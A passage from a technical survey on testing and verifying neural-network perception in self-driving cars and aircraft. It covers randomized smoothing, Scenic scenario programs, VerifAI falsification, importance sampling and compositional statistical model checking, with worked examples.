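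The result can also be too strict. For the two-pixel network with changes of up to 0.2, the best linear formula has a gap of about 0.094, and the lowest value after subtracting this gap is −0.05. With enough samples, DeepPAC would therefore not pass a network that the case split proved robust. With changes of up to 0.1, the lowest value is 0.25 and the network passes.

Li and colleagues report that, in experiments with 20 networks, DeepPAC was faster and more precise than PROVERO and used fewer samples. They judged precision against the distances that a formal verifier could prove and those at which attacks succeeded. The sample size depends on the number of coefficients but not on the number of units in the network. A separate coefficient for every value in a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels would require about 30 million samples at the settings above, so the formula for a large image must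 have far fewer coefficients than the image has values.

### Measuring the inputs on each path

Probabilistic symbolic analysis calculates the share exactly instead of sampling. The technique comes from ordinary software. *Counting the Number of Solutions to Constraints* (2020) gives the example of a program that checks whether n − 10 > 30 when n is already known to be a whole number from 21 to 50. Ten of the 30 possible values pass the check, so if all 30 are equally likely, the program takes the branch for passing values a third of the time.

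A network with max(0, ·) units has similar branches, because each unit is either on or off. *Symbolic Execution for Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes how to write out the conditions for a path through such a network and pass them to a solver. *Towards Rigorous Understanding of Neural Networks via Semantics-preserving Transformations* (2023) explains that these conditions divide the inputs into separate regions, and that the network is a single linear formula within each region.

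In the two-pixel network with changes of up to 0.3, B is a square with sides of 0.6 and an area of 0.36. Where x₁ ≥ x₂, the margin is 2x₂ − 0.5, so the network fails in the strip where x₂ lies between 0.2 and 0.25, which has an area of 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03. Where x₁ < x₂, the network never fails. The share of failures is 0.03/0.36, or exactly one in twelve. The network fails throughout the strip, which also answers the "any" question.

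The calculation requires listing and measuring every region, and both become impractical for large networks. *MCPA* (2019) calls exact counting intractable in practice even for ordinary programs. Analysts then enclose a region in boxes and sample from the boxes, which brings back the statistical error.

Recent papers propose other approximations. *Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation on Neural Networks via Grids Approximation* (2026) uses a grid to track the probability density of all inputs through the network, and *Distribution and Clusters Approximations as Abstract Domains in Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation* (2026) replaces the grid with distributions or clusters. *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Robustness Verification* (2025) takes ranges for a network's output probabilities, such as 0.3 to 0.4 for a red light, and computes the probability range for a logical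 driving rule that uses them. Computing that range exactly can require checking all 2ⁿ combinations of upper and lower bounds for n outputs.

### From votes to a certified radius

Randomized smoothing builds a new classifier that adds random noise to every pixel value, runs the original network on many noisy copies and returns the most common label. If the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, a theorem links the measured share of copies with that label to the labels of nearby images. It can show that the new classifier, though not the original network, gives the same label to every image within a certain distance. SATYA also took votes among random neighbours, but its error bound covered only the vote for one image.

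Let p be the probability that the original network labels a noisy copy correctly, and suppose that p is above one half. The vote then gives the correct label for every image closer than

R = σΦ⁻¹(p),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The reason is that two nearby images have largely overlapping clouds of noisy copies, so the network cannot be right on nearly all of one cloud and wrong on most of the other. A standard result on hypothesis tests, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, identifies the worst case. In that case a flat boundary separates correct answers from wrong ones, and the image moves straight towards it. After a move of distance d, the probability of a correct answer is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), which stays above one half as long as d is less than R.

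The tester does not know p and has to bound it from samples. If all 100,000 noisy copies receive the correct label and the tester accepts an error probability of 0.001, solving p¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ = 0.001 gives a lower bound of 0.99993 for p. Since Φ⁻¹(0.99993) is about 3.8, the certified radius is about 3.8σ. Even ten million copies, all labelled correctly, would raise the radius only to about 4.8σ.

The radius R is a straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. With σ = 0.25 and brightness running from 0 to 1, R is about 0.95, so a single pixel value can change by almost its whole range. If all 150,528 values of a photograph change equally, each can change by only about 0.6 of one brightness level.

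The certificate covers the smoothed classifier, not the original one. The original network may mislabel images well within R, because the theorem assumes only that it labels most noisy copies correctly. A car therefore gains protection only if it uses the vote, which requires running the network many times for each frame. At the speed Pei and colleagues measured for VGG-19, 100,000 runs would take about ten minutes.

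Baluta and colleagues point out that a developer who uses smoothing should prefer the network with the smaller share of failures around the image, even if its nearest failure is closer.

### Changes that a camera might meet

A critic can object that these checks do not address the failures that happen on roads. The reflective strips in Kidd and Spivey's tests change many pixels by a large amount in a regular pattern. A proof for changes of two brightness levels does not cover these strips, and uniform random changes would almost never produce them.

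Testers can include in B any change that a program can generate. VeriVis checks rotation and brightness, and Pei and colleagues added simulated fog by blurring a fog pattern by different amounts and laying it over the image. They found hundreds of violations in MobileNet, Google's service and a self-driving model.

Bound propagation can handle such changes too, if the program that makes them is a network. Ladner and colleagues describe a problem set in which a trained generator takes a handwritten digit and a few numbers that control its slant, and produces the slanted digit. The verifier joins the generator to the classifier and propagates bounds from the control numbers through both. Six tools settled all 72 questions, with 64 proofs and 8 counterexamples.

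The permitted changes can still be far too small. Another problem set, MetaRoom, tests whether a classifier still recognises an indoor object when the camera moves. Three tools settled 99 of the 100 problems and proved the property in 93, but the movements were only about a hundredth of a millimetre or a few ten-thousandths of a degree. The specification also lets each pixel vary independently within its range over the movement, so it includes many images that no camera position would produce.

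Sampling has no such difficulty with large changes. A tester could draw strips of varying width, position and brightness on a pedestrian's coat and use PROVERO or multi-level splitting to measure how often the detector fails. The tester would still need to compare the drawn strips with photographs of real ones.

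## Describing driving and flying scenes as programs and searching them for failures

A driving scene can include reflective strips, a road, parked cars and weather. In a simulator, testers can vary all of these together and run the whole car in the resulting scenes, but they first have to describe which scenes to build. They can do this with a scenario program, which describes a family of situations and a probability distribution over them. *Scenic* (2018) introduced a language of the same name for writing these programs, and several later testing tools build on it.

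### Legal scenes and their frequencies

*Querying Labelled Data with Scenario Programs for Sim-to-Real Validation* (2021) gives "bumper-to-bumper traffic" as an example of a situation that a single program can describe. Such a program covers many concrete scenes, each with specific values for the weather, the time of day, and the position and colour of every object. The program below, in simplified Scenic, describes a pedestrian near a parked car.

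```
weather = Options({'clear': 0.75, 'rain': 0.25})
carDist = (10, 30)
pedDist = (10, 30)

ego = Car at 0 @ 0
Car at 3 @ carDist
Pedestrian at 5 @ pedDist

require pedDist > carDist
require weather == 'clear' or pedDist < 20
```

The car under test, `ego`, stands at the origin, and `3 @ carDist` means 3 metres to the right and `carDist` metres ahead. An interval such as `(10, 30)` stands for a random number between 10 and 30, with all values equally likely. The first requirement puts the pedestrian beyond the parked car, which may hide them from the camera. The second keeps the pedestrian within 20 metres when it rains.

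The legal scenes are those that satisfy both requirements. The program also determines how often each kind of scene occurs, and the requirements change these frequencies. Scenic draws all the random values, discards the scene if it violates a requirement, and starts again. On average, 24 of every 32 draws have clear weather. Half of these fail the first requirement, and the other 12 are accepted. Only one of the eight rainy draws satisfies both requirements, so rain occurs in one accepted scene in 13, although the first line of the program gives it a probability of one in four. Similarly, the parked car stands 25 to 30 metres away in a quarter of all draws but in only a sixteenth of the accepted clear scenes.

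A failure rate measured with this program would underweight rain. The tester could draw `pedDist` first, from the range that the weather permits, and then draw `carDist` between 10 and `pedDist`. Every draw would then be legal, and a quarter of the scenes would still have rain on average. The extended version of the paper, *Scenic* (2020), gives the language a formal semantics that assigns a probability to each way of evaluating an expression, so the distribution is well defined even when nobody has calculated it.

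### The robustness score

A simulated run either satisfies a temporal-logic formula or violates it. Most runs of a reasonably good system satisfy it, but that result alone does not help a search for failures, because a run that almost violates the formula counts the same as one that satisfies it easily. Many tools therefore calculate a robustness score, which measures by how much a run satisfies (positive) or violates (negative) the formula. This score is unrelated to the local robustness of a network around one image.

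For the requirement "always keep more than 5 metres away", the score at each moment is the distance in metres minus 5. "Always" means that the overall score is the lowest of these scores.

| Time (seconds) | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance in run A (metres) | 21 | 14.5 | 9.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 1.5 |
| Distance in run B (metres) | 21 | 14.5 | 8.0 | 4.2 | 4.2 | −0.8 |

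Run A passes with 1.5 metres to spare, and run B is a counterexample. Among the other operators, "eventually" takes the maximum over time, "and" takes the smaller of two scores, and "not" reverses the sign. If a formula combines metres with metres per second, the quantity with the larger numbers can dominate, so some tools first divide each quantity by a typical value.

An optimiser uses the scores of past runs to choose the next scene. Suppose that runs with the pedestrian 28, 24 and 20 metres ahead score 6.1, 4.2 and 2.1. The score falls by about half a metre for every metre the pedestrian moves closer, so it should reach zero near 16 metres, and the optimiser tries 15. Bayesian optimisation does this with many features at once. It fits a curve to the scores, estimates the curve's uncertainty in each region, and picks a scene where the score is likely to be low or is still uncertain. Cross-entropy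 sampling draws a batch of scenes, keeps those with the lowest scores, and shifts the sampling distribution towards them before drawing the next batch.

These methods need a score that changes as the scene changes. If a detector fails only when the car behind the pedestrian is orange, and every other colour gives the same score, the search will find the failure only by chance. Formulas can also produce flat scores. In *Guiding Neuro-Symbolic Scenario Generation with Spatio-Temporal Logic*, Bonin, Giacomarra and colleagues (2026) describe a motorbike that comes within a safety distance of a pedestrian. "Is a motorbike" and "is a pedestrian" are either true or false, so a score built from them cannot measure how close the scene is to danger. They therefore use the categories only to select road users, and calculate the score from the speeds of those selected.

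Random variation in the simulator's traffic or timing also causes a problem, because the same scene gets a different score on each run. If two scenes have true scores of 0.5 and 0.2 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, an optimiser that runs each scene once will rank them in the wrong order 42% of the time. Averaging 100 runs of each reduces this to about 2%, but takes 100 times as much computation. A single negative score may also be a fluke, so a tester should repeat the scene before treating it as a typical failure.

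### VerifAI's loop

Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues (2019), in *VERIFAI*, combined these parts into a toolkit. It works in a loop:

1. The tester defines a feature space, which lists what can vary, such as the positions and colours of cars. A Scenic program can define it.
2. A sampler picks a point in this space. Passive samplers ignore earlier results. They include random sampling and the Halton sequence, which spreads points evenly by filling the largest gaps first (1/2, 1/4, 3/4, 1/8 and so on). Active samplers, such as Bayesian optimisation and cross-entropy, use the scores.
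3. A simulator builds the scene and runs the complete system in it.
4. A monitor calculates the robustness score and returns it to the sampler.
5. VerifAI records counterexamples in an error table, with one row per failure and one column per feature, and looks for features that the failures share.
6. The tester generates new training images from the failures and retrains the network.

In one experiment, a simulated car had to change lanes to avoid traffic cones and a broken-down car. A neural network estimated the distance to the cones, and the lane change began when the estimate fell below 15 metres. The sampler could vary the position and orientation of every object, the colour of the broken-down car, and the speed and reaction time of the car under test. Sampling showed that the network missed the cones when the broken-down car behind them was orange, so the car under test changed lanes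 too late and crashed.

Scenic originally conflicted with active sampling, because a program fixed the distribution of scenes, which an active sampler has to change. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) let an outside sampler choose some of a program's values. A program can now draw the colours of two cars at random while Bayesian optimisation chooses the distance between them. The program's requirements still apply, and a scene that violates one has no run to score, so VerifAI sends the sampler a special value that marks the rejection.

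### An emergency-braking system with a neural detector

Running the whole system for every candidate image is slow. Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017), in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, reduced the work by first identifying where a detector's mistakes could matter. They modelled a car approaching a stationary vehicle at up to 40 mph (64 km/h) from up to 60 metres away. Radar measured distances up to 30 metres. Beyond that, the system depended on a camera and an image classifier. The formula required the distance between the two vehicles to stay above zero.

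Dreossi and colleagues replaced the classifier with two abstractions, simpler models that stand in for a component during verification. One always recognised the vehicle, and the other never did. At some combinations of speed and distance, the car avoids a collision when it uses the first abstraction but not when it uses the second, so the outcome depends on the real classifier. They call these combinations the region of uncertainty, and they needed to test images only there. This assumes that never recognising the vehicle is the worst possible behaviour. That is plausible for this formula, but it would not hold if a detector that recognised the vehicle intermittently could do more harm.

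They then studied the classifier alone. They placed a picture of a car on a photograph of a desert road and varied its sideways position, its distance and the brightness, using 1,000 evenly spread combinations. From the answers they built a map of where the classifier was likely to fail. For the network AlexNet, the map disagreed with the real answer on 8.7% of 300 random test pictures, and for Inception-v3 on 17.3%. The map only suggested where to look, because the last step ran the full system with the real classifier. AlexNet tended to miss cars in the middle of the road, and this decided whether the simulated car crashed:

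| Initial speed | Initial distance | Vehicle's position in the picture | Robustness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph (40 km/h) | 40 m | middle | −24.60 |
| 27 mph (43 km/h) | 45 m | middle | −23.86 |
| 27 mph (43 km/h) | 45 m | right | 9.09 |
| 31 mph (50 km/h) | 56 m | middle | −24.38 |
| 31 mph (50 km/h) | 56 m | left | 12.41 |

A score of −24.60 means that the simulated distance fell to −24.6 metres, so the model evidently let the car drive through the obstacle. A negative score indicates a crash, but its size does not measure how bad the crash was.

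Some errors were harmless. Inception-v3 failed to recognise a car less than 5 metres away, in the middle of a cluster of correct answers, but the system used radar at that distance. The researchers tried three other candidates on the full system, including one at 28 mph from 50 metres, and none of them led to a collision either.

In a second simulator, a small network had to recognise cows on the road and was right on 95% of its validation images. The researchers varied the cow's position and rotation and the amount of red in the image, and found a cluster of errors. Most of the simulations they ran with these images ended in a collision, though they give no count. The concentration of errors in one kind of scene would not have been apparent from the 95% accuracy alone.

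### An aircraft that follows the runway centreline

Fremont and colleagues applied the full VerifAI loop to TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a runway. A neural network takes images from a camera on the right wing and estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its angle to it. A hand-written controller uses these estimates to steer. Boeing gave the testers the network without telling them which images it had been trained on, so they could not guess its weaknesses from its training data.

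Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. Because the tests could start up to 8 metres away, the researchers relaxed the requirement to

◇[0,10] □ (distance from centreline ≤ 1.5),

where ◇[0,10] means "at some moment in the first 10 seconds". The aircraft must come within 1.5 metres by then and stay there until the run ends at 30 seconds. Waiting longer only removes moments from the "always" part, so the score is simply 1.5 minus the largest distance from the centreline between seconds 10 and 30.

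The Scenic program drew the time uniformly between 6 am and 6 pm and the starting point uniformly along 2,000 metres of runway, with the aircraft turned by up to 30 degrees. Two thirds of the scenes were dry. For the rainy scenes, it drew only from cloud types that can produce rain, which avoided the distortion that rejecting scenes would have caused.

The aircraft satisfied the formula in only 55.2% of about 4,000 random runs, and it left the runway in 9.1%. Plots of the score against each feature showed that the aircraft did badly in the early morning and on clear afternoons. The afternoon result was surprising because the images were bright and sharp. The aircraft also veered off the runway when it started between about 1,350 and 1,500 metres along, where another runway crosses and hides the markings.

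The researchers noticed that the aircraft's own shadow appears in the image shortly after noon and is much fainter under cloud. To test whether the shadow caused the afternoon fluctuations, they simulated cloudless scenes at different times of day, with and without shadows. The fluctuations disappeared without shadows. They also replayed the counterexamples using the true position and angle instead of the network's estimates. The aircraft then always satisfied the formula, so the network, rather than the controller, had caused all of these failures.

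They retrained the network in several ways, each time with as many images as Boeing had used:

| Training images | Runs that satisfied the formula | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing's original set | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Random scenes from the program | 82% | 3.9% |
| Evenly spread scenes (Halton) | 83% | 0.6% |
| Extra scenes at the crossing and the start of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |

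With about 4,000 runs per network, the fall from 3.9% to 0.6% is too large to be chance, but the difference between 82% and 83% could be. For the last network, the researchers raised the share of images taken on the stretch around the crossing from 20% to 50%. The aircraft then rarely left the runway there, though it still typically strayed by several metres. Along the rest of the runway, this network did worse than the other two retrained networks.

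Adding failures to an existing training set was less successful. The researchers further trained the network that had been trained on random scenes, using 20% more images. More random scenes raised its success rate to 85%. Scenes from a distribution that cross-entropy sampling had concentrated on failures left it at 82%, and images of the crossing alone lowered it to 73%. A set of failures is therefore not automatically a good training set. Fremont and colleagues call the remaining 14% failure rate clearly too high for a safety-critical system, and note that TaxiNet was a prototype not meant for deployment.

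### Deriving scenes from a requirement

In these studies, people decided which scenes to describe. Many traffic rules apply only in special circumstances, such as when another vehicle reaches a junction first, and random scenes seldom include them. *STADA* (Saha, Woodlief and colleagues, 2026) generates scenes from the rule itself. The researchers write each rule as "if this situation arises, the car must do that", and their tool works out the different ways the "if" part can come true.

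One rule applies when the car starts to follow another vehicle too closely, meaning that it is too close to the other vehicle, in the same lane and behind it. Before that moment, at least one of these three conditions must be false, which gives seven combinations, four of them physically possible. STADA builds starting scenes in Scenic for each possible combination and plans routes that should lead to the situation. During the simulation, it slows other vehicles that are ahead of the tested car and speeds up those behind it, so that they stay close enough to interact.

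The researchers ran STADA with two learned driving agents in CARLA, a driving simulator. For the rule about following too closely, STADA produced all four combinations, while the best alternative produced two. It never got two vehicles to reach a junction in exactly the same frame, but it succeeded with both agents when the researchers relaxed the condition to "eventually both are at the junction". It also failed to make either agent overtake a car by using the opposite lane, because the agents stayed behind the car in front whatever route they received.

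Coverage here means that the situation arose, and Saha and colleagues do not report how often the agents then broke the rule. All the runs used one map at noon in clear weather, so they varied the traffic but hardly tested the agents' vision.

*Declarative Scenario-based Testing with ROADLOGIC* (Bartocci, Gambi and colleagues, 2026) starts from a description of the whole manoeuvre. In OpenSCENARIO DSL, an industry language, a tester can write that one car begins 10 to 20 metres behind another and ends 5 to 10 metres ahead in the same lane, without specifying how it gets there. RoadLogic divides the road into cells one metre long and one lane wide, and a logic solver finds a sequence of moves that satisfies the description. A motion planner turns the moves into realistic driving, and a monitor checks the finished run against the original description.

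The solver searches by changing the last step of its previous plan, so the resulting runs were nearly identical. Randomizing the starting distances and other values made the runs much more varied, but some then failed the monitor's check and others timed out.

One run also showed that the tested formula for overtaking was incomplete. The formula required car 1 to start behind car 2, be to its left at some point, and finish ahead of it in the same lane. In the run, car 1 moved left and then car 2 followed it into the left lane. This satisfied every condition but was not what the tester meant by overtaking. Adding a clause that keeps car 2 in its lane rules out this case.

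### Language models and diffusion models as generators

Writing formulas takes skill, so several groups have used language models to write them. Saha and colleagues tested one such system, ScenicNL, for comparison, and it turned only three of eight descriptions into Scenic programs that ran. They used it with GPT-4-0613, a 2023 model, and prompted it once per description, so the result is weak evidence about current models.

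*Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses six newer models and checks their drafts automatically. A model receives a description of a scene, such as a lead vehicle braking hard, and drafts temporal-logic clauses. Each clause names the vehicle whose path it may change. A type checker rejects drafts that, for example, require impossible accelerations or let the tested car react before the danger is visible, and returns the errors for correction.

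A solver then edits an ordinary traffic scene, which often comes from a diffusion model, a network that generates data by removing noise in steps. The solver first changes the attacking vehicle's path as little as possible while the tested car stays on its original course. It then looks for a response by the tested car, beginning 0.6 seconds after the attack becomes observable. If a clause could move both vehicles, the solver could keep the tested car safe most easily by moving the attacker out of the way. When the researchers allowed this, the share of valid scenes fell from 71% to 1%.

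A scene counts as valid only if the attack takes place and the tested car can avoid a collision, since an unavoidable crash reveals nothing about a driving system. Separate programs checked validity without using the solver's formulas. They confirmed 203 of the 204 scenes that the formula's own monitor had accepted. But the monitor was stricter than necessary and rejected 81 of the 284 scenes that these programs found valid.

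Those figures come from formulas that the researchers wrote for two kinds of attack. When language models drafted the formulas, for a broader mix of 14 crash types, 152 of 698 attempts (22%) gave a valid scene. When the models wrote the search objective as program code instead of logic, 100 of 698 did. In the comparison that the researchers had chosen in advance, logic was ahead by only 4 percentage points (95% interval −8 to 14), so its advantage is uncertain. The type checker was clearly useful, because the 111 first drafts it rejected produced 3 valid scenes when run as they were and 15 after correction.

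Bonin and colleagues use logic to directly guide a diffusion model that turns a list of random numbers into the paths of all the road users in a scene. Their tool, STRELGen, repeatedly adjusts these numbers in the direction that raises the robustness score of a formula describing a danger, such as a fast vehicle close to a cyclist. A penalty discourages improbable numbers, which tend to produce unrealistic traffic. In one test, the number of scenes in which a vehicle came within 0.9 metres of another road user rose from 5 of 30 to 19 of 30. In two other tests, it rose from 0 to 5 and from 0 to 7.

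The four 2026 papers report coverage, validity and cost in different terms:

| | Coverage | Valid scenes | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| STADA (Saha and colleagues) | 12 of 15 feasible situations; best alternative 5 | Counted only through coverage | 80 simulations; overtook the best alternative's final result after 10 to 12 |
| RoadLogic (Bartocci and colleagues) | 7 descriptions | All 70 basic runs matched their descriptions | Minutes per run in most cases |
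| Logic drafts and solver (Zeng and colleagues) | 11 of the 16 NHTSA crash types that the data could express | 71% of 400 attempts; 57% for a hand-tuned objective | 194 seconds per attempt on one processor thread; about 650 scenes an hour in batches on a graphics card |
| STRELGen (Bonin and colleagues) | 3 formulas, each on one recorded scene | 100% satisfied the formula; 13.6% without guidance | 0.15 seconds per search step, previously 8 |

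The validity figures are not comparable. STRELGen restarts with new random numbers whenever a search fails, which partly explains its 100%, and a scenario that satisfies its formula may still describe a danger that no driver could have avoided. Except for STADA, these tools generate vehicle paths, not camera images, so a tester of a pedestrian detector still has to render the scenes.

### Reading the result of a search

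A guided search that finds no failure does not bound the failure rate, because the sampler may have spent nearly all its runs in one harmless region. Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia therefore do not expect their method to prove such systems correct.

If the simulator has no noise, an evenly spaced grid can rule out blocks of failures above a certain size. With ten values for each of three features, 1,000 passing runs rule out any block that spans at least a tenth of every feature's range. The grid can miss smaller blocks, such as Inception-v3's isolated error. Six features at the same spacing would take a million runs.

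The number of failures a search finds does not give the failure rate, because the search changes how often each kind of scene is sampled. Fremont and colleagues used cross-entropy sampling to search for failures of the network they had trained on random scenes. After about 1,200 runs, the sampler placed 79% of the starting points between 1,400 and 1,600 metres along the runway, compared with 10% under the original program. Suppose that the aircraft fails in 90% of the runs that start there and in 10% of the others. It would then fail 18% of the time under the original program, which matches the measured rate, but 73% of the time under the sampler's distribution. A tester who knows both distributions can correct for the difference, as some methods for estimating failure rates do.

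The generator's settings can have an equally large effect. Zeng and colleagues found that a learned planner called Flow Planner failed in 14% of 82 scenes in which the vehicle ahead brakes. They then changed the formula so that the vehicle ahead braked to a standstill and the tested car had to decelerate at more than 4 metres per second squared to stop behind it. The planner then failed in 57% of the same 82 cases.

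## Estimating how often a system fails across described situations

A tester can estimate a system's failure rate by drawing scenes from the scenario program's distribution, running the system in each one and counting the failures. This is the simplest form of statistical model checking.

### Counting the runs that pass

In *Scenario-Based Compositional Statistical Model Checking for Safety Specifications*, Pomalapally, Raeesi and colleagues (2026) tested a neural network that drives a simulated car. One requirement, Tollgate, forbids the car from staying below a speed threshold for more than three consecutive time steps. A monitor with five states can check this. Four states track the number of consecutive slow steps, from 0 to 3, and the fifth records a violation. A slow step moves the monitor to the next state, and a fast step returns it to 0 unless the car has already broken the rule.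 A run passes if the monitor never reaches the fifth state.

On a straight road followed by an intersection, 675 of 1,000 runs passed. By Hoeffding's inequality, the true probability of passing lies within 0.043 of 0.675 at 95% confidence. The network had not been trained to meet this requirement, so the low pass rate is not evidence of a defect.

For rare failures, the tester cares about the error relative to the true failure probability p. With N runs, the standard error of the estimate is about √(p/N), so a relative error of ε requires

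N ≈ 1/(pε²).

Estimating a failure probability of p = 0.00001 with a relative error of ε = 10% takes ten million runs. The tester needs to see about 100 failures to reach that precision, however rare failures are.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws dangerous scenes more often than they occur and then corrects for having done so. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios* (2016) is an early application to automated driving. Let p(x) be the probability of scene x under the test distribution and f(x) the probability that the system fails in it. The tester draws scenes from another distribution q, called the proposal, and counts each failure as p(x)/q(x) instead of 1. The average count is then

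Σ q(x) · [p(x)/q(x)] · f(x) = Σ p(x) · f(x),

which is the failure rate under the original distribution.

Suppose there are only two kinds of scene, and a detector fails only when the pedestrian wears reflective strips:

| Scene | Test distribution p | Proposal q | Weight p/q | Detector fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strips | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.002 | 80% |
| No strips | 0.999 | 0.5 | 1.998 | never |

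The true failure rate is 0.001 × 0.8 = 0.0008. In 1,000 runs from the proposal, about 500 contain strips, and about 400 of those fail. Each failure counts as 0.002, so the estimate is about 400 × 0.002 / 1,000 = 0.0008, with a standard error of about 0.00003. Plain sampling would need about 830,000 runs to be as precise.

The ideal proposal would draw only failures, in proportion to how often they occur. Every weight would then equal the failure rate, so a single run would give the exact answer. As O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) explain in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, constructing this proposal requires already knowing the failure rate. Testers therefore approximate the proposal, often with cross-entropy sampling.

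### When the proposal misses a failure region

Suppose the detector also misses every pedestrian under an umbrella, and that such pedestrians appear in another 0.1% of scenes. The true failure rate is now 0.0018. If the proposal never samples scenes with umbrellas, the estimate stays at 0.0008, with the same small standard error. *Adaptive Testing for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates* (2022) rules this out by requiring the proposal to give a positive probability to every scene that can occur and lead to a failure.

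A proposal that meets this condition can still give misleading estimates. If it draws an umbrella once in 100,000 scenes, each scene with an umbrella has a weight of 0.001/0.00001 = 100. A test of 1,000 runs has a 99% chance of containing no umbrella, and its estimate is then about 0.0008, less than half the true failure rate. Most of the remaining tests contain one umbrella, which adds 100/1,000 = 0.1 to the estimate and makes it more than fifty times too high. The average over many tests is correct, but almost every individual test underestimates the failure rate.

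The tester can't detect such an underestimate from the runs alone, because the standard error is calculated only from the weights that were sampled. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) shows that general-purpose methods can underestimate failure rates in this way and that standard diagnostic checks can miss it.

*Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022) describes one remedy, a proposal that mixes several distributions, one for each dangerous region. This helps only with regions that the tester has found. The tester can also draw half of the scenes from the original distribution. No weight can then exceed 2, so the estimate is at worst about as precise as plain sampling with half as many runs. But a test of 1,000 runs would still have only about a 40% chance of including an umbrella.

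Arief and colleagues calculate an upper bound on the failure rate instead of an estimate. They train a classifier to mark out a set of scenes that contains all the failures, and use importance sampling to measure the probability of that set. A crude classifier makes the set too large, so the bound is too high rather than too low. The guarantee that the set contains every failure depends on the assumption that increasing an input never turns a failure into a success. This is plausible for the speed of an approaching car but doubtful for clothing, given AAA's mixed results with high-visibility outfits.

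### Rare-event sampling on a simulated highway

O'Kelly and colleagues used importance sampling to test two learned driving systems, one relying mainly on lidar (a laser sensor) and one on camera images. The tested car shared a 2-kilometre stretch of Interstate 80 in California with five other vehicles. To make the test distribution realistic, they trained neural networks to imitate drivers recorded on that road. They then varied the vehicles' starting positions, speeds and driving styles. A run counted as dangerous if the time to collision fell below a threshold.

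The learned proposals boxed in the tested car and made the vehicles behind it about 20% faster. They produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous runs as plain sampling, which is the speed-up that O'Kelly and colleagues report. The gain in precision was sometimes smaller. The table gives the estimated number of dangerous runs per million for the lidar system, with standard errors:

| Method | Runs | Threshold 0.14 seconds | Threshold 0.20 seconds |
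|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 1,300,000 | 12.4 ± 3.1 | 1,860 ± 38 |
| Plain sampling | 100,000 | 20 ± 14.1 | 1,850 ± 136 |
| Importance sampling | 100,000 | 19.8 ± 8.9 | 1,640 ± 140 |

At the stricter threshold, plain sampling would need about 2.5 times as many runs to match the standard error of importance sampling. At the looser threshold, importance sampling gives no gain. The 100,000 runs also do not include the 500,000 used to learn the proposal, in 100 rounds of 5,000. Plain sampling with all 600,000 runs would have had a standard error of about 4.5 per million at the stricter threshold, half that of importance sampling. For the camera system, learning took only 20,000 runs.

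For the camera system, the importance-sampling estimate was 33% to 56% lower than the plain one at all four thresholds. This could happen if the proposal neglected a dangerous region. It could also be chance, because the largest difference is only about 2.5 standard errors, and the plain estimate at the strictest threshold is based on about six dangerous runs. A long plain run, like the one for the lidar system, could have settled the question, but camera simulations ran about 15 times slower.

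O'Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that the probability is meaningful only if the model of ordinary traffic is accurate. If it isn't, the sampler can still find dangerous situations, but its estimate of how often they occur will be wrong.

### Building long drives from short ones

Testers usually have to simulate each route separately to estimate its failure rate, even when routes share the same kinds of road. Pomalapally and colleagues instead simulate four short pieces of road, called primitives: a straight road (S), an intersection (X), a roundabout (O) and a curve (C). They combine the results to estimate the pass rate on longer routes, such as S → X, without simulating those routes.

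Multiplying the pass rates of the pieces would give the wrong pass rate for the whole route. A car that is slow for the last two steps of the straight and the first two of the intersection stays within the Tollgate limit on each piece but exceeds it on the whole route. The method therefore tracks the state of the monitor from one piece to the next.

Suppose that 80% of runs leave the straight with a slow-step count of 0, 15% leave with a count of 2, and 5% have already broken the rule. The researchers can replay each recorded intersection run through the monitor from any starting count, with no new simulation. If 10% of the intersection runs break the rule from a count of 0 and 40% do so from a count of 2, the total violation rate is

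0.05 + 0.80 × 0.10 + 0.15 × 0.40 = 0.19.

The pass rate is 81%, whereas multiplying the separate pass rates would give 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5%.

The intersection runs may also start from the wrong mix of speeds and positions. If half of them start fast, but 80% of cars leave the straight fast, each fast start should count as 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and each slow start as 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. This is importance sampling, with the intersection's own starting states as the proposal. Let μ(a) be the share of runs that leave the straight with the monitor in state a. The share that end the intersection in state b is

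Σₐ μ(a) · (1/N) Σᵢ wₐ(i) · [run i takes the monitor from a to b],

where N is the number of intersection runs and the bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise. The weight wₐ(i) is the density of run i's starting state among cars leaving the straight in monitor state a, divided by its density among the intersection's starts. The published formula divides by the number of runs that go from a to b instead of by N, which must be a misprint, because without the weights every share would equal 1.

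Both densities are estimated by placing a small bell curve on each observed state and adding the curves. When a route continues with randomly chosen or randomly ordered pieces, the method averages over the choices or orders.

Pomalapally and colleagues tested seven routes against four requirements, which gave 28 pairs. For each pair, they compared the combined estimate, based on 1,000 runs of each primitive, with 1,000 simulations of the full route. The average gap was 0.039. The largest gap was 0.116, on a route made of a straight followed by the other three pieces in random order. The requirement was that the car eventually hold a large steering angle for three steps. The full simulations gave 0.310, and the combined estimate was 0.426. They attribute this gap to a poor match between the states in which one piece ends and the next begins.

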